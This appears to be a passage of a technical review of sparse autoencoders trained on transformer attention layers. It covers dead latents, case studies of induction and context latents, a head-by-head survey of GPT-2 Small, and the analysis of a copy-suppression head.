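The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the activation is too small by λ/2, an error called shrinkage. A Gated SAE avoids this by splitting the encoder into two parts, one that determines which latents are on and one that estimates how strongly, and applying the L1 penalty only to the first. The two parts use the same encoder directions and differ only in scale and offset, which makes a Gated SAE equivalent to an ordinary SAE with a threshold for each latent. A latent keeps its full value above its threshold and is off otherwise.

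"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated and ordinary SAEs on concatenated z in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B, as well as on other sites. In layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 10.8 recovered 69% of the loss, while a Gated SAE with an L0 of 10.1 recovered 84%, even though the ordinary one had 50% more latents (196,608 against 131,072). Ordinary SAEs needed an L0 of roughly 25 to 33 to recover as much. The ordinary SAE's reconstructions were also only about 72% of the correct length, while the Gated SAE's were almost exactly the right length.

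The same researchers ran a more careful rating study than the one on GPT-2 Small. It had twelve rating slots, five for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B, and covered 342 latents, a third of them from attention layers. The raters judged each latent interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable without knowing which kind of SAE it came from, although a debugging problem meant they knew which Gemma-7B latents came from attention layers. Interpretability ratings did not differ detectably between attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream (p = 0.92). On attention outputs, Gated and ordinary SAEs also scored about the same. Some raters were more generous than others, which is a reason for caution about ratings by only two people.

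Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) later released *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for every layer of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained the attention SAEs on concatenated z, as Kissane and colleagues had done. Each layer has attention SAEs of two sizes, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B model and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B model. That makes 136 attention SAEs, each in several versions with different L0. The whole release, including SAEs at other sites, took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

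These SAEs also have a threshold for each latent, but their training penalizes the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their activations. This penalty does not favor smaller activations. Since a count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximation to adjust the thresholds.

Lieberum and colleagues used the raw change in loss as their main measure. In the middle layers of both models, SAEs on attention and MLP outputs consistently raised the loss less than those on the residual stream. The share of variance that each SAE failed to explain was about the same at all three sites, so the attention SAEs did not reconstruct their inputs more accurately. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that errors in one attention layer matter less because the layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

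The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on 19 December 2025. The attention SAEs again read concatenated z. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0s of 10 and 100, and four layers of each model have a wider choice. The training penalty grows with the square of the distance between the actual L0 and the target, which makes it easier to get an SAE with a chosen L0. There are also versions for the chat-tuned models. The download page for one of these, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, puts the attention SAEs in a folder called "attn_out_all", although in much of the literature "attention output" means the vector after W_O.

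### Dead latents and low-rank activations

Larger dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, linked dead latents in attention layers to the shape of the activations, which vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.

They measured this shape with the effective rank. First subtract the mean from a large set of activations and find their singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which are proportional to the spread of the activations along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, and calculate

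effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If four directions have equal shares of 0.25, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, it is about 2, although the activations still have components along all four directions.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,520, or 62% of its dimensions. MLP outputs and the residual stream were typically near 90%. The gap was similar in GPT-2 Small, where the effective rank out of 768 dimensions was 515 (67%) for the attention output, 703 for the MLP output and 656 for the residual stream. In Llama's middle layer, the strongest 39% of the attention output's directions were enough to recover 99% of the loss, whereas the MLP output and the residual stream each needed more than 95% of theirs.

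However, attention outputs do not always have a lower effective rank than the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had the lower effective rank (990, against 1,122 for the attention output), and the same was true in Qwen3-8B on computer code. Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in all of these models.

Wang, Ge and colleagues then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B and counted the latents that never activated over 10 million tokens:

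| | Effective rank | Dead at L0 32 | Dead at L0 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had far more dead latents at every layer and sparsity. Effective rank can't fully explain this. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 nearly half the latents were dead in one and almost none in the other.

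Some latents may never become active because they start training with random directions. These SAEs keep only the k most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. A latent that points mainly in directions where the activations barely vary will produce small values, never reach the top k, and so receive no gradient. Wang, Ge and colleagues say that the cause is unresolved and could also involve how training proceeds or competition between latents.

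Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts the latents in directions that the activations use. They find the 768 directions with the largest singular values, project the random decoder vectors onto the space these directions span, copy the result to the encoder, and then train as usual. In layer 15, with an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4. The usual remedy, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss, left 55.

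Almost half the dictionary had been dead, but reviving it reduced the reconstruction error by only 5% and the increase in the model's loss by 6%. The new initialisation also worked less well in layer 7, where it left about 5,300 latents dead, compared with 98 for the auxiliary loss. It still gave a more accurate reconstruction there than the auxiliary loss did, so a low count of dead latents is not a good measure of an SAE by itself.

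The most striking result is for a dictionary of a million latents, where the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%. The researchers had to change the optimiser as well as the initialisation, because at that size the new initialisation alone left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did. The standard optimiser, Adam, updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so it keeps moving a latent's weights in an old direction while the latent is inactive. SparseAdam, which replaced it, updates only the weights that currently have a gradient.

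Dead latents can have another cause, which seems to matter less for language models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider activations x with a large mean μ. Before training, the input to a latent with encoder vector w is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, the second term can never bring the sum above zero, and the latent is dead from the start. How often this happens depends on γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents that can never become positive is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero for γ = 1 and about 39% for γ = 15, roughly the value in the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the mean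 before training solves the problem.

Autoencoders trained with the same settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3. The mean does not explain the low rank of attention outputs, because Wang, Ge and colleagues subtracted it before measuring the rank. Simon and colleagues found a few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, where most of the variance lay in a few directions and latents therefore still died after the mean was subtracted. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction prevented these deaths, which supports the idea that uneven variance can kill latents.

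For attention in Llama-3.1-8B, the dead-latent counts all come from SAEs trained on the layer's output after W_O. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that concatenated z has a higher effective rank than this output. The variance of the output along a unit direction e equals the variance of z along the direction of v = W_Oᵀe, multiplied by ‖v‖². W_O makes ‖v‖ small for some directions e, which accounts for much of the output's low rank. An SAE on concatenated z should therefore have fewer dead latents.

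The figures from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who did train on concatenated z, are consistent with that. In layer 6 of Gemma-7B, at least 97% of latents were alive in their ordinary attention SAEs, compared with 5% to 39% in their ordinary residual-stream SAEs. However, they used resampling, and they found little pattern in which of their SAEs had many dead latents. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of live latents in their widest attention SAEs ranged from 97% in layer 4 to 56% in layer 28.

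## Case studies of single latents

Kissane and colleagues picked three latents from the two-layer model and studied each in detail to check whether interpretations based on a dashboard are correct. They tested when the latent is active, which heads and source tokens activate it, and how it affects the model's predictions.

### Reading a dashboard

The dashboard for latent 18 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small suggests that the latent detects an earlier "16" and predicts the next number. The latent's top texts include a sports schedule that goes from "Aug 16" to "Aug 17", a numbered list of states, and a news report about suspects "aged 16 to 43". The texts share no subject, but in nearly all of them the source token with the largest DFA is "16". On Neuronpedia, the latent raises the score of "17" most, by about 4.4, followed by "18" at 3.4. It raises the score of "17" even where a different number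 follows, as in the report about suspects.

The latent is active on 0.008% of tokens, or about one in 12,500. Its head attribution score is 0.50 for head 9.1 and at most 0.07 for any other head. The score understates head 9.1's share of the latent because it adds up the lengths of the slices, and the eleven short slices from the other heads have a considerable total length. If we square the lengths first, head 9.1 has more than 90% of the total.

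A latent from layer 2 is much harder to interpret. According to Neuronpedia, its top head scores only 0.26, and the tokens it raises most include "angular", "RGB" and "flows", each by little more than 1. These effects may be weak partly because nine more layers can use the latent's output before the model makes a prediction.

Both pages also have a label written by the language model GPT-4o mini. The label for the layer 2 latent, "concepts related to scale and magnitude in various contexts", is too vague to test. The label for the number latent, "references to historical figures and their accomplishments", is wrong, so anyone searching the labels for latents that continue a series would miss that latent.

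### Specificity and sensitivity

To test a reading, one can write a short program, called a proxy, that marks every token where the latent should be active. Running the proxy and the SAE on the same text gives two measures:

specificity = active tokens that the proxy marks / all active tokens

sensitivity = active tokens that the proxy marks / all tokens that the proxy marks

If the proxy marks 100 tokens and the latent is active on 80, of which 60 are marked, the latent's specificity is 75% (60 of 80) and its sensitivity is 60% (60 of 100). Elsewhere in machine learning, these measures are usually called precision and recall. Specificity usually depends on how strongly the latent is active, so researchers plot it against activation strength.

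A high specificity means little if the proxy is too broad. A proxy that marked every token would give every latent a specificity of 100%. The case studies therefore also check each latent's effect on the model's predictions, as Bricken and colleagues did.

### "Board" is next by induction

One latent in the second layer of the two-layer model is active when the current token came directly before "board" earlier in the text. In "blackboard: shared black", it is active on the second "black" and raises the score of "board". It therefore performs induction, but only to predict "board".

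Kissane and colleagues wrote a proxy that marks tokens where this pattern occurs. The proxy marked nearly all the tokens on which the latent was strongly active, but many weak activations fell on unmarked tokens. In a million tokens of text, they found 68 that the proxy marked but on which the latent was off. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that the model should not have predicted "board" in these places, often because there was a stronger case of induction for another token.

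One miss came from a program with many names that start with "on". Near the top, "Board" follows "on". Further down, a line contains "onChallengeAdd" and then starts to repeat it. After the second "on" in that line, "Challenge" is a much better prediction than "Board".

This explanation is sensible, but it changes the interpretation after the fact. The proxy tests whether "board" followed the current token earlier in the text, whereas the revised interpretation also requires "board" to be a likely next token. The count of 68 can't be converted to a rate without the number of tokens the proxy marked. The researchers reported a correlation of 0.50 between the latent's activation and the proxy's marks. Even a latent active on exactly the marked tokens would usually score below 1, because its activations would vary in strength while the marks are binary.

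The researchers also tested two other explanations. The latent might respond to induction in general, whatever the next token. They ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where induction applies throughout the second copy, and the latent was active only where "board" came next. The latent might also respond whenever the model predicts "board", for any reason. They wrote a sentence about a student running fingernails down a chalkboard. The model confidently predicts "board" after "chalk" in this sentence, but the latent was inactive. When they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard to the same sentence, the latent became active.

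Head 1.6, a known induction head, accounts for 94% of the variance in DFA over 10 million tokens. Most of the variance by source position comes from earlier "board" tokens, and their share exceeds 99.9% when the latent's activation is above 5. So the head copies "board" from its earlier position, as the usual account of induction predicts.

DFA can't show what the head relies on to find "board". To test this, the researchers took a text containing "motherboard" and changed its first "mother" to "chalk", so that induction would no longer predict "board" after a later "mother". They then swapped activations between the two versions and found that the latent depended on the output of head 0.2, a previous-token head, at the first "board". This again fits the usual account of induction, in which an earlier head records which token came before.

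Finally, the researchers ran the model on 10 million tokens and removed the latent from the layer's output wherever it was active. Of the total increase in the model's loss, 82% fell on tokens where "board" was the correct next token. A latent in this layer can affect the prediction directly or through the MLP that follows. When they removed only the direct effect, the share was 84%, compared with 55% when they removed only the effect on the MLP. The direct effect was also larger. The latent therefore mainly predicts "board", although its effect through the MLP is less clear.

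Kissane and colleagues call the latent monosemantic, meaning it has a single role. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (ICML 2026) sets two requirements for monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The ablation is good evidence that the latent matters causally. None of the tests involved splitting the latent, for example into one for "blackboard" and one for "keyboard", so the claim holds only if "board" induction is the right level of detail.

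### Questions with "Which" and texts about pets

The other two latents track context. One is active in questions that begin with "Which". Kissane and colleagues call this local context because it is usually short and has a clear end, here the question mark. Their proxy marks the ten tokens after "Which", stopping early at punctuation, and it agreed well with strong activations. The medium-strength false positives were all questions that began with a lower-case "which", so they were errors in the proxy.

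Several heads together produce this latent, and three of them each account for more than 10% of the variance in DFA. Across all heads, the word "Which" accounts for more than half of the variance, and for more than 95% when the activation is above 2. The researchers traced the information back to the first layer's MLP at the position of "Which". In an SAE trained on that MLP's output, the latent for the word "Which" had by far the largest effect on the attention latent.

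The latent's main direct effect is to raise the score of the question mark. It is active throughout the question, so it must do this long before the question ends. Presumably other parts of the model determine when the sentence is complete, and this latent makes a question mark more likely than a full stop.

The pets latent is active in texts about pets, often from the first mention of an animal to the end of the text. It raises the scores of words such as "dog", "pet" and "canine". The researchers listed pet words and had the proxy mark every token after any of them. The latent was highly specific to these tokens, but this is an easy test because the proxy keeps marking tokens after the subject has changed. For both context latents, the paper reports specificity but no count of misses, so the evidence about when they are active is weaker than for "board".

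A single head can produce this kind of latent by attending from each position to earlier words like "dog" or "veterinary" and copying information from them. If it gives those words enough attention, its output indicates that the text is about pets, however far back they are. In the head that contributes most to the latent, pet words account for most of the variance in DFA, and for over 90% when the activation is above 2. The researchers call this "high-level context", and the context can be long compared with one question. However, the SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about how a model keeps track of the subject of a whole document.

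### A search for induction latents

The "board" latent suggested that there might be similar latents for other tokens. Kissane and colleagues looked for them automatically in the same dictionary:

1. They selected latents with a head attribution score of at least 0.6 for head 1.6. There were 586.
2. For each one, they found the token B whose score it raises most.
3. They took 200 random texts containing B and looked for pairs AB, where A is the token before B.
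4. They checked that the latent was off on A the first time a pair occurred and on at A every later time. A latent passed if this held in more than 60% of cases.

Of the 586 latents, 450 (77%) passed the test. As a control, the researchers ran it on 500 latents with a score below 0.1 for head 1.6, and 3 passed. The search also worked in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with slightly looser thresholds. There, 117 of the 158 latents selected for induction head 6.9 passed, and none of the controls did.

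A latent that was active on every repeated token would often pass the test too, but this cannot explain most of the 450 latents. Repeated tokens are common, so if hundreds of latents were active on all of them, the average number of active latents per token would be far above the measured 12. The test also doesn't check that the information comes from earlier copies of B, which DFA could have confirmed. The count may also be too low, because the search left out head 1.4, which is in the same layer and shows some induction.

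The 586 candidates make up about 5% of the live latents, and those that passed about 3.6%. Giving every token in the vocabulary a clean induction latent would take about four times as many latents as are live in this dictionary, but the SAE recovers most of the loss with the latents it has. It probably has separate latents for the tokens that the model copies often and approximates the rest by combining several latents.

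*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found instead that small groups of latents recurred across several tasks that a model must work out from its prompt, even though the tasks had different vocabularies and formats. The overlap was greater in two newer SAE designs than in ReLU SAEs, the type that Kissane and colleagues used. This suggests that an operation such as induction can have a few dedicated latents shared by all tokens. However, an SAE on concatenated z would also have to represent which token was copied, because the induction head's output contains that token's value vector, which differs from token to token.

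The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the work on induction latents and suggests that induction heads may be only part of broader representations spread across a model. The latents in this search are poor evidence for that, because the researchers selected ones that belong mostly to one head. The "Which" latent is a better example of a representation spread across several heads.

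### Families in GPT-2 Small

The SAEs for GPT-2 Small also contain induction latents and both kinds of context latent. In addition, Kissane and colleagues found several families that they had not come across in the two-layer model, although they did not check all of its latents. Four of these families match kinds of head that other researchers had already described:

| Family | Layer | Active when | Main source tokens | Main heads |
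|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | the current token has occurred before | its earlier copy | 3.0 |
| Successor | 9 | a series of numbers, dates or letters is under way | the previous items | 9.1 |
| Name-mover | late layers | a name from the text may come next | earlier mentions of the name | 9.9 and 9.6 |
| Suppression | 10 | a token from the text should be less likely | earlier copies of the token | 10.7 |

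Source tokens help distinguish similar families of latents. Duplicate-token and induction latents are both active on repeated tokens, but duplicate-token latents draw on the earlier copy, while induction latents draw on the token after that copy. Name-mover and suppression latents both draw on earlier copies of a token, but name-mover latents raise that token's score and suppression latents lower it.

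Name-mover latents were common among the first 30 random latents the researchers examined in each layer. This suggests that predicting names might be a surprisingly large part of what the late attention layers do, but it is weak evidence because the sample from each layer was small and names are easy to spot on a dashboard.

Earlier researchers identified these heads without SAEs, so the agreement with their work is encouraging. But the researchers who trained the SAEs acknowledge that knowing what to expect made the familiar families easier to find, so they have probably missed others.

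Kissane and colleagues found one latent that they hadn't expected. It is in layer 9 and predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". To predict it, the model has to combine two facts, that the current words are "and a" and that a number came before them. The researchers would have expected an MLP to do this, because its neurons can respond to combinations.

Attention can also combine facts by matching queries with keys. A head could have a query at "a" that matches the keys of nearby numbers. It would attend to "two" only when both the phrase and the number were present, and could then copy out a signal for "half". Nobody has shown that GPT-2 Small uses this mechanism.

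### Weak activations

All three latents in the case studies matched their interpretations better when strongly active. Kissane and colleagues suggest possible reasons, using "board" as their example. Some apparent errors may come from the proxy, which misses looser forms of induction that the latent detects. The dictionary may also be too small. If a feature has no latent of its own, the SAE has to approximate it with several others, which are then weakly active in texts that don't fit their main role.

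The third reason is superposition. Suppose a latent's encoder vector has length 1, and the direction of an unrelated feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it. When that feature has a strength of 20, it adds 2 to the latent's input. Unless the latent's bias is low enough to cancel this, the unrelated feature weakly activates the latent.

Counting errors of this kind overstates their importance, because weak activations change the layer's output less than strong ones. When the researchers weighted each activation of the "board" latent by its strength, most of the total came from cases of "board" induction.

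Weak activations also carry some information. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with SAEs on the MLP outputs of a small language model. They showed people or language models four texts that activated a latent about equally and one that didn't activate it, and asked which was the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Accuracy was up to 20% lower for weak activations, but still well above chance.

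In another version, the latent was active on all five texts, but much more weakly on one. When the other four had the strongest activations, a language model found the weak one 51% of the time. Weak and strong activations of the same latent can therefore look different, so a label based only on the strongest texts may not fit the weaker ones. If attention latents behave the same way, this is a reason to show random activations on the dashboard as well as the top 20 texts.

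### What activating examples leave out

Even a full set of activations doesn't show which texts should have activated a latent but didn't. The search for missed cases of "board" addressed this problem for one latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated a similar test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

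This method was applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were at fault, human judges compared those that had failed to activate a latent with real activating texts. The judges found 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% when the new text was itself a real example.

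One known cause of a latent staying off where it should apply is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a mathematics latent might be off in a text about algebra because an algebra latent is on. The SAE then uses one fewer active latent, but the examples that activate the general latent don't reveal the cases it misses.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. So a dictionary large enough to have an induction latent for every token might also have more latents that fail to activate when they should.

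Tian and colleagues did not test attention SAEs, and their method would work poorly for many attention latents. Each example contained only ten tokens on either side of the active one, and they excluded latents that were often inactive on these short excerpts. An induction latent depends on the earlier copy of the token pair, which may be a hundred tokens back, and a pets latent may depend on a dog mentioned several sentences earlier. Testing such latents requires longer excerpts or a proxy that scans the whole text.

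## A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small

Krzyzanowski used latents to describe every head in GPT-2 Small, whereas the case studies went from a latent to the heads behind it. For each head, Krzyzanowski ranked the latents in its layer by their head attribution score for that head, read the dashboards of the top ten, and recorded any groups of related latents as possible roles of the head. If all ten perform induction, for example, the head is probably an induction head.

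The survey looked at only ten latents per head, while each layer's dictionary has at least 24,576. Over all 12 layers, it covered at most 1,440 of about 344,000 latents, or 0.4%. These aren't a typical sample, because the ranking favours latents whose decoder vectors lie mostly in one head's slice. Kissane and colleagues, who included the survey in their paper, acknowledge that it therefore misses behaviour that several heads produce together. A latent can also make a head's top ten with a low score. Even the top latents for head 1.8, which seems to track long-range context, have only a small share of their decoder weights in that head's slice.

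### Roles by depth

The top latents become more abstract up to layer 9, and then less so:

| Layers | Typical latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | single tokens, pairs of tokens, some verbs and pieces of names | 0.1: six variants of a latent for "of" |
| 4 | grammatical structure, families of related verbs | 4.5: descriptions of things as typical or extreme |
| 5–6 | induction, and much that is hard to group | 6.5: short phrases about building agreement |
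| 7–8 | reasons, compound phrases, time and distance | 8.5: "either A or B", "neither C nor D" |
| 9 | specific, complex concepts | 9.2: subjects such as discrimination and safety |
| 10 | physical properties, tense, counterfactuals | 10.5: "if", "would", "until" |
| 11 | grammatical adjustments, completions of token pairs | 11.4: nine latents that copy a single letter |

The later layers still have some simple latents, including ones for single tokens and for completing web addresses. The return to grammar in layer 11 makes sense, since no later layer could turn an abstract concept into a choice of token. Krzyzanowski, posting as robertzk, also reported that 39 of the 144 heads had a surprising group of latents that had not appeared in any earlier head.

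Krzyzanowski found layers 5 and 6 the hardest to interpret, apart from their induction heads. Yet both layers were about average for the model in the earlier ratings of random latents, so the difficulty was probably in finding something that the ten latents of one head had in common. Layer 8 had the lowest share of interpretable latents, but Krzyzanowski found clear groups there.

Other methods give a different picture of the early layers. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes heads by how their weights map input tokens to output tokens. It used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in each head's mappings, and found one for 60–96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. The early layers' result may be lower because later layers use these heads' outputs, which don't correspond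 to particular words. A dashboard also shows the texts that activate a latent, so it can make an early head interpretable even when the head's effect on the vocabulary is unclear.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) also covered all 144 heads, but it described which tokens each head attends to instead of what the head outputs. A language model wrote Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. A program's score is the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of the smaller of the predicted and real weights, divided by the sum of the larger. The best program for each head in GPT-2 Small scored 69% on average. Early layers were generally harder to fit, although the survey found their latents simple.

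A program can score high without capturing what a head is for. Many of the best-fitting programs mainly attend to the first token, which heads often do when they have little to contribute. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to an earlier name, and the program gives a weight of 1 to the first token. The score is 0.9/1.1, or 82%, even though the program gives the name no weight. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. This could mean that many heads attend in similar ways, though they may still copy quite different information.

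### Notable heads

Some heads had a clear common theme in most or all of their top latents:

| Head | Apparent role | Evidence from the top latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | duplicate-token | 9 of 10 |
| 0.9 | long-range context | latents for headlines and sequential lists |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 8 of 10 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 10 of 10 |
| 5.5 | induction | induction latents |
| 6.9 | induction | 10 of 10 |
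| 8.1 | preposition-copying | 10 of 10 |
| 11.3 | long-range context | latents that track a text's subject |

Earlier research had already assigned these roles to heads 3.0, 4.11, 5.5 and 6.9. The survey also identified copy suppression in head 10.7 and succession in head 9.1. According to robertzk, the annotator mostly didn't know beforehand which heads other researchers had studied. This makes the agreement better evidence than the earlier discovery of familiar latent families, where the researchers knew what to look for. But the agreement was incomplete, since some heads that take part in the name-completion task had no top latents reflecting that role, possibly because they mostly do other things.

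The preposition-copying head was new. Its ten latents copy different prepositions in the same way. Each draws mainly on an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and raises the score of that same preposition. The survey also suggests that head 11.3 might adjust the model's confidence in its predictions, but this is a guess based on dashboards, and no experiment tested it.

### Counting the roles

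Krzyzanowski classified each head by whether its ten latents were conceptually related:

| Top ten latents | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related (plausibly one role) | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else (polysemantic) | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues estimate from this that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the first row (130 of 144, or 90.3%). If the eight heads with minor exceptions are also counted as having one role, the share falls to 122 of 144, or 84.7%.

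The choice affects some of the best-known heads. Nine of the top ten latents for head 0.5 and eight of the top ten for head 3.0 are duplicate-token latents, which fits the definition of a minor exception. The 90% figure for polysemantic heads therefore appears to include two standard examples of duplicate-token heads. These heads may be polysemantic, since earlier researchers could have missed a second role, but one or two odd latents are weak evidence of one.

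### The lower-bound argument

Kissane and colleagues argue that 90% is a lower bound. They reason that one unrelated latent is enough to show that a head has more than one role, but ten related latents are only weak evidence that it has just one, because other roles may appear further down the ranking. If they are right, a closer look could remove heads from the group of 14 but not add any.

This would follow if every latent judged unrelated were in fact unrelated, but the paper gives reasons to doubt that. A pattern may be too abstract to see in a few latents, and an SAE may learn latents that don't reflect anything real in the model. Either problem could make a head with one role look polysemantic, so 90% may be too high.

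Even rare errors of this kind matter, because all ten latents have to look related. Suppose a head has one role, and each of its top latents has a 5% chance of looking unrelated, independently of the others. The chance that all ten look related is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance of one or two exceptions is about 39%. With 22 such heads, we would expect 13 with no exceptions and 9 with one or two. The survey found 14 and 8, which is about what we would expect if all the minor exceptions were errors, although real but minor second roles could also produce these counts.

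The same arithmetic applies to roles that the survey missed. If 5% of a head's latents belong to a second role, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. Ranking by attribution score could make a miss more likely. If a head performs induction alone but tracks context together with three other heads, for example, its context latents would have lower scores and might not reach the top ten.

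The latents chosen might also differ under another ranking. The main alternative ranks latents by each head's share of the variance in DFA, which takes much more computation. The two rankings were correlated on a sample of heads but differed more for a few, such as head 8.5. Krzyzanowski recommends the DFA ranking to anyone who repeats the survey.

Even with a perfect ranking, the count would depend on how broadly one defines a role. All ten latents of head 5.10 respond to the context and raise the scores of words that suit it. Krzyzanowski classified the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues accept that one could call it a general context head with a single role. The preposition-copying head counts as having one role because its latents perform the same operation on different words. By that standard, head 5.10 could fairly be said to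 have one role too. A broad enough definition would give every head one role, since they all copy information from earlier tokens.

There was also only one annotator, so we don't know how often a second person would have drawn the groups differently. This uncertainty affects the exact percentage much more than the general conclusion, because 58 of the 130 polysemantic heads would have to have only one role for the share to fall to half. Most heads in GPT-2 Small therefore probably have several roles, at least as Krzyzanowski defined them, but the 90% estimate could be too high or too low. For most individual heads, dashboards are the only evidence so far, although an ablation experiment did support two unrelated roles for head 10.2.

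*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) misreports the survey's estimate of polysemantic heads as "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads in GPT-2". Krzyzanowski classified a head as polysemantic when its latents seemed to have unrelated meanings, a judgment that usually requires interpreting at least some of them. For example, the survey describes head 7.5 as highly polysemantic but still identifies latents for family relationships among its top ten.

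He et al. use the figure as evidence for attention superposition, under the point that most heads have attention patterns nobody can interpret. But the survey didn't classify heads by their attention patterns. The figure would fit better under their point that a few heads are polysemantic, though it suggests that far more than a few are.

### One head studied in depth

McDougall and colleagues investigated how much of head 10.7's behaviour is copy suppression. Their work shows what it takes to support a claim about a single head.

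They began with real text, sampling from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect. These account for half of the head's total benefit to the model's loss. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
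- It was also one of the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three.

They then examined the head's weights. When they passed each token in the vocabulary through the OV circuit, the token was among the ten most suppressed in 84.7% of cases. For the QK circuit, they built a query from the direction that predicts a token and compared it with a key for every token in the vocabulary. The best match was the predicted token's own key in 95.7% of cases. A head that only attends to similar tokens might also pass this test, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so they also tried queries built from ordinary token representations. The results differed enough to suggest that the head responds to the model's predictions and not just to similar tokens.

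Finally, they ran the test behind the overall figure of 76.9%, in which they removed everything from the head except copy suppression. On the output side, they kept only the part of each contribution that lowers the score of the attended token. On the attention side, they kept only contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. They measured what was left as follows:

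effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

Here D is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which measures how much the predictions change. The result is 100% if restricting the head leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it changes them as much as removing the head's direct effect does.

Restricting the attention side alone preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting the output side alone preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is on the output side. Some of it could still be a looser form of copy suppression. For example, the head might also suppress other forms of the attended word, which this test would partly discard. In the 1% of cases where removing the head did the most damage, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

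This research also shows how one role can look like several. Head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name in the name-completion task. On repeated random tokens, it does the opposite of induction, lowering the score of the token that should come next. It ranks first among GPT-2 Small's heads for both behaviours, and copy suppression can explain both, since in each case other parts of the model promote copying a token from the text. A list of the head's behaviours alone would not show this shared mechanism. McDougall and colleagues still can't say exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

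Detailed study can also confirm that a head has several roles. Gould and colleagues looked at the predictions that one successor head in another model improved most, and found four main kinds of behaviour. Besides continuing series, the head completed acronyms, an apparently unrelated task. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weights of head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2 Small, into separate directions. The strongest responds to the first token of a sequence, while others separate people from actions. It is debatable whether each direction counts as a role, for the same reason as with the contexts of head 5.10.

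### Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

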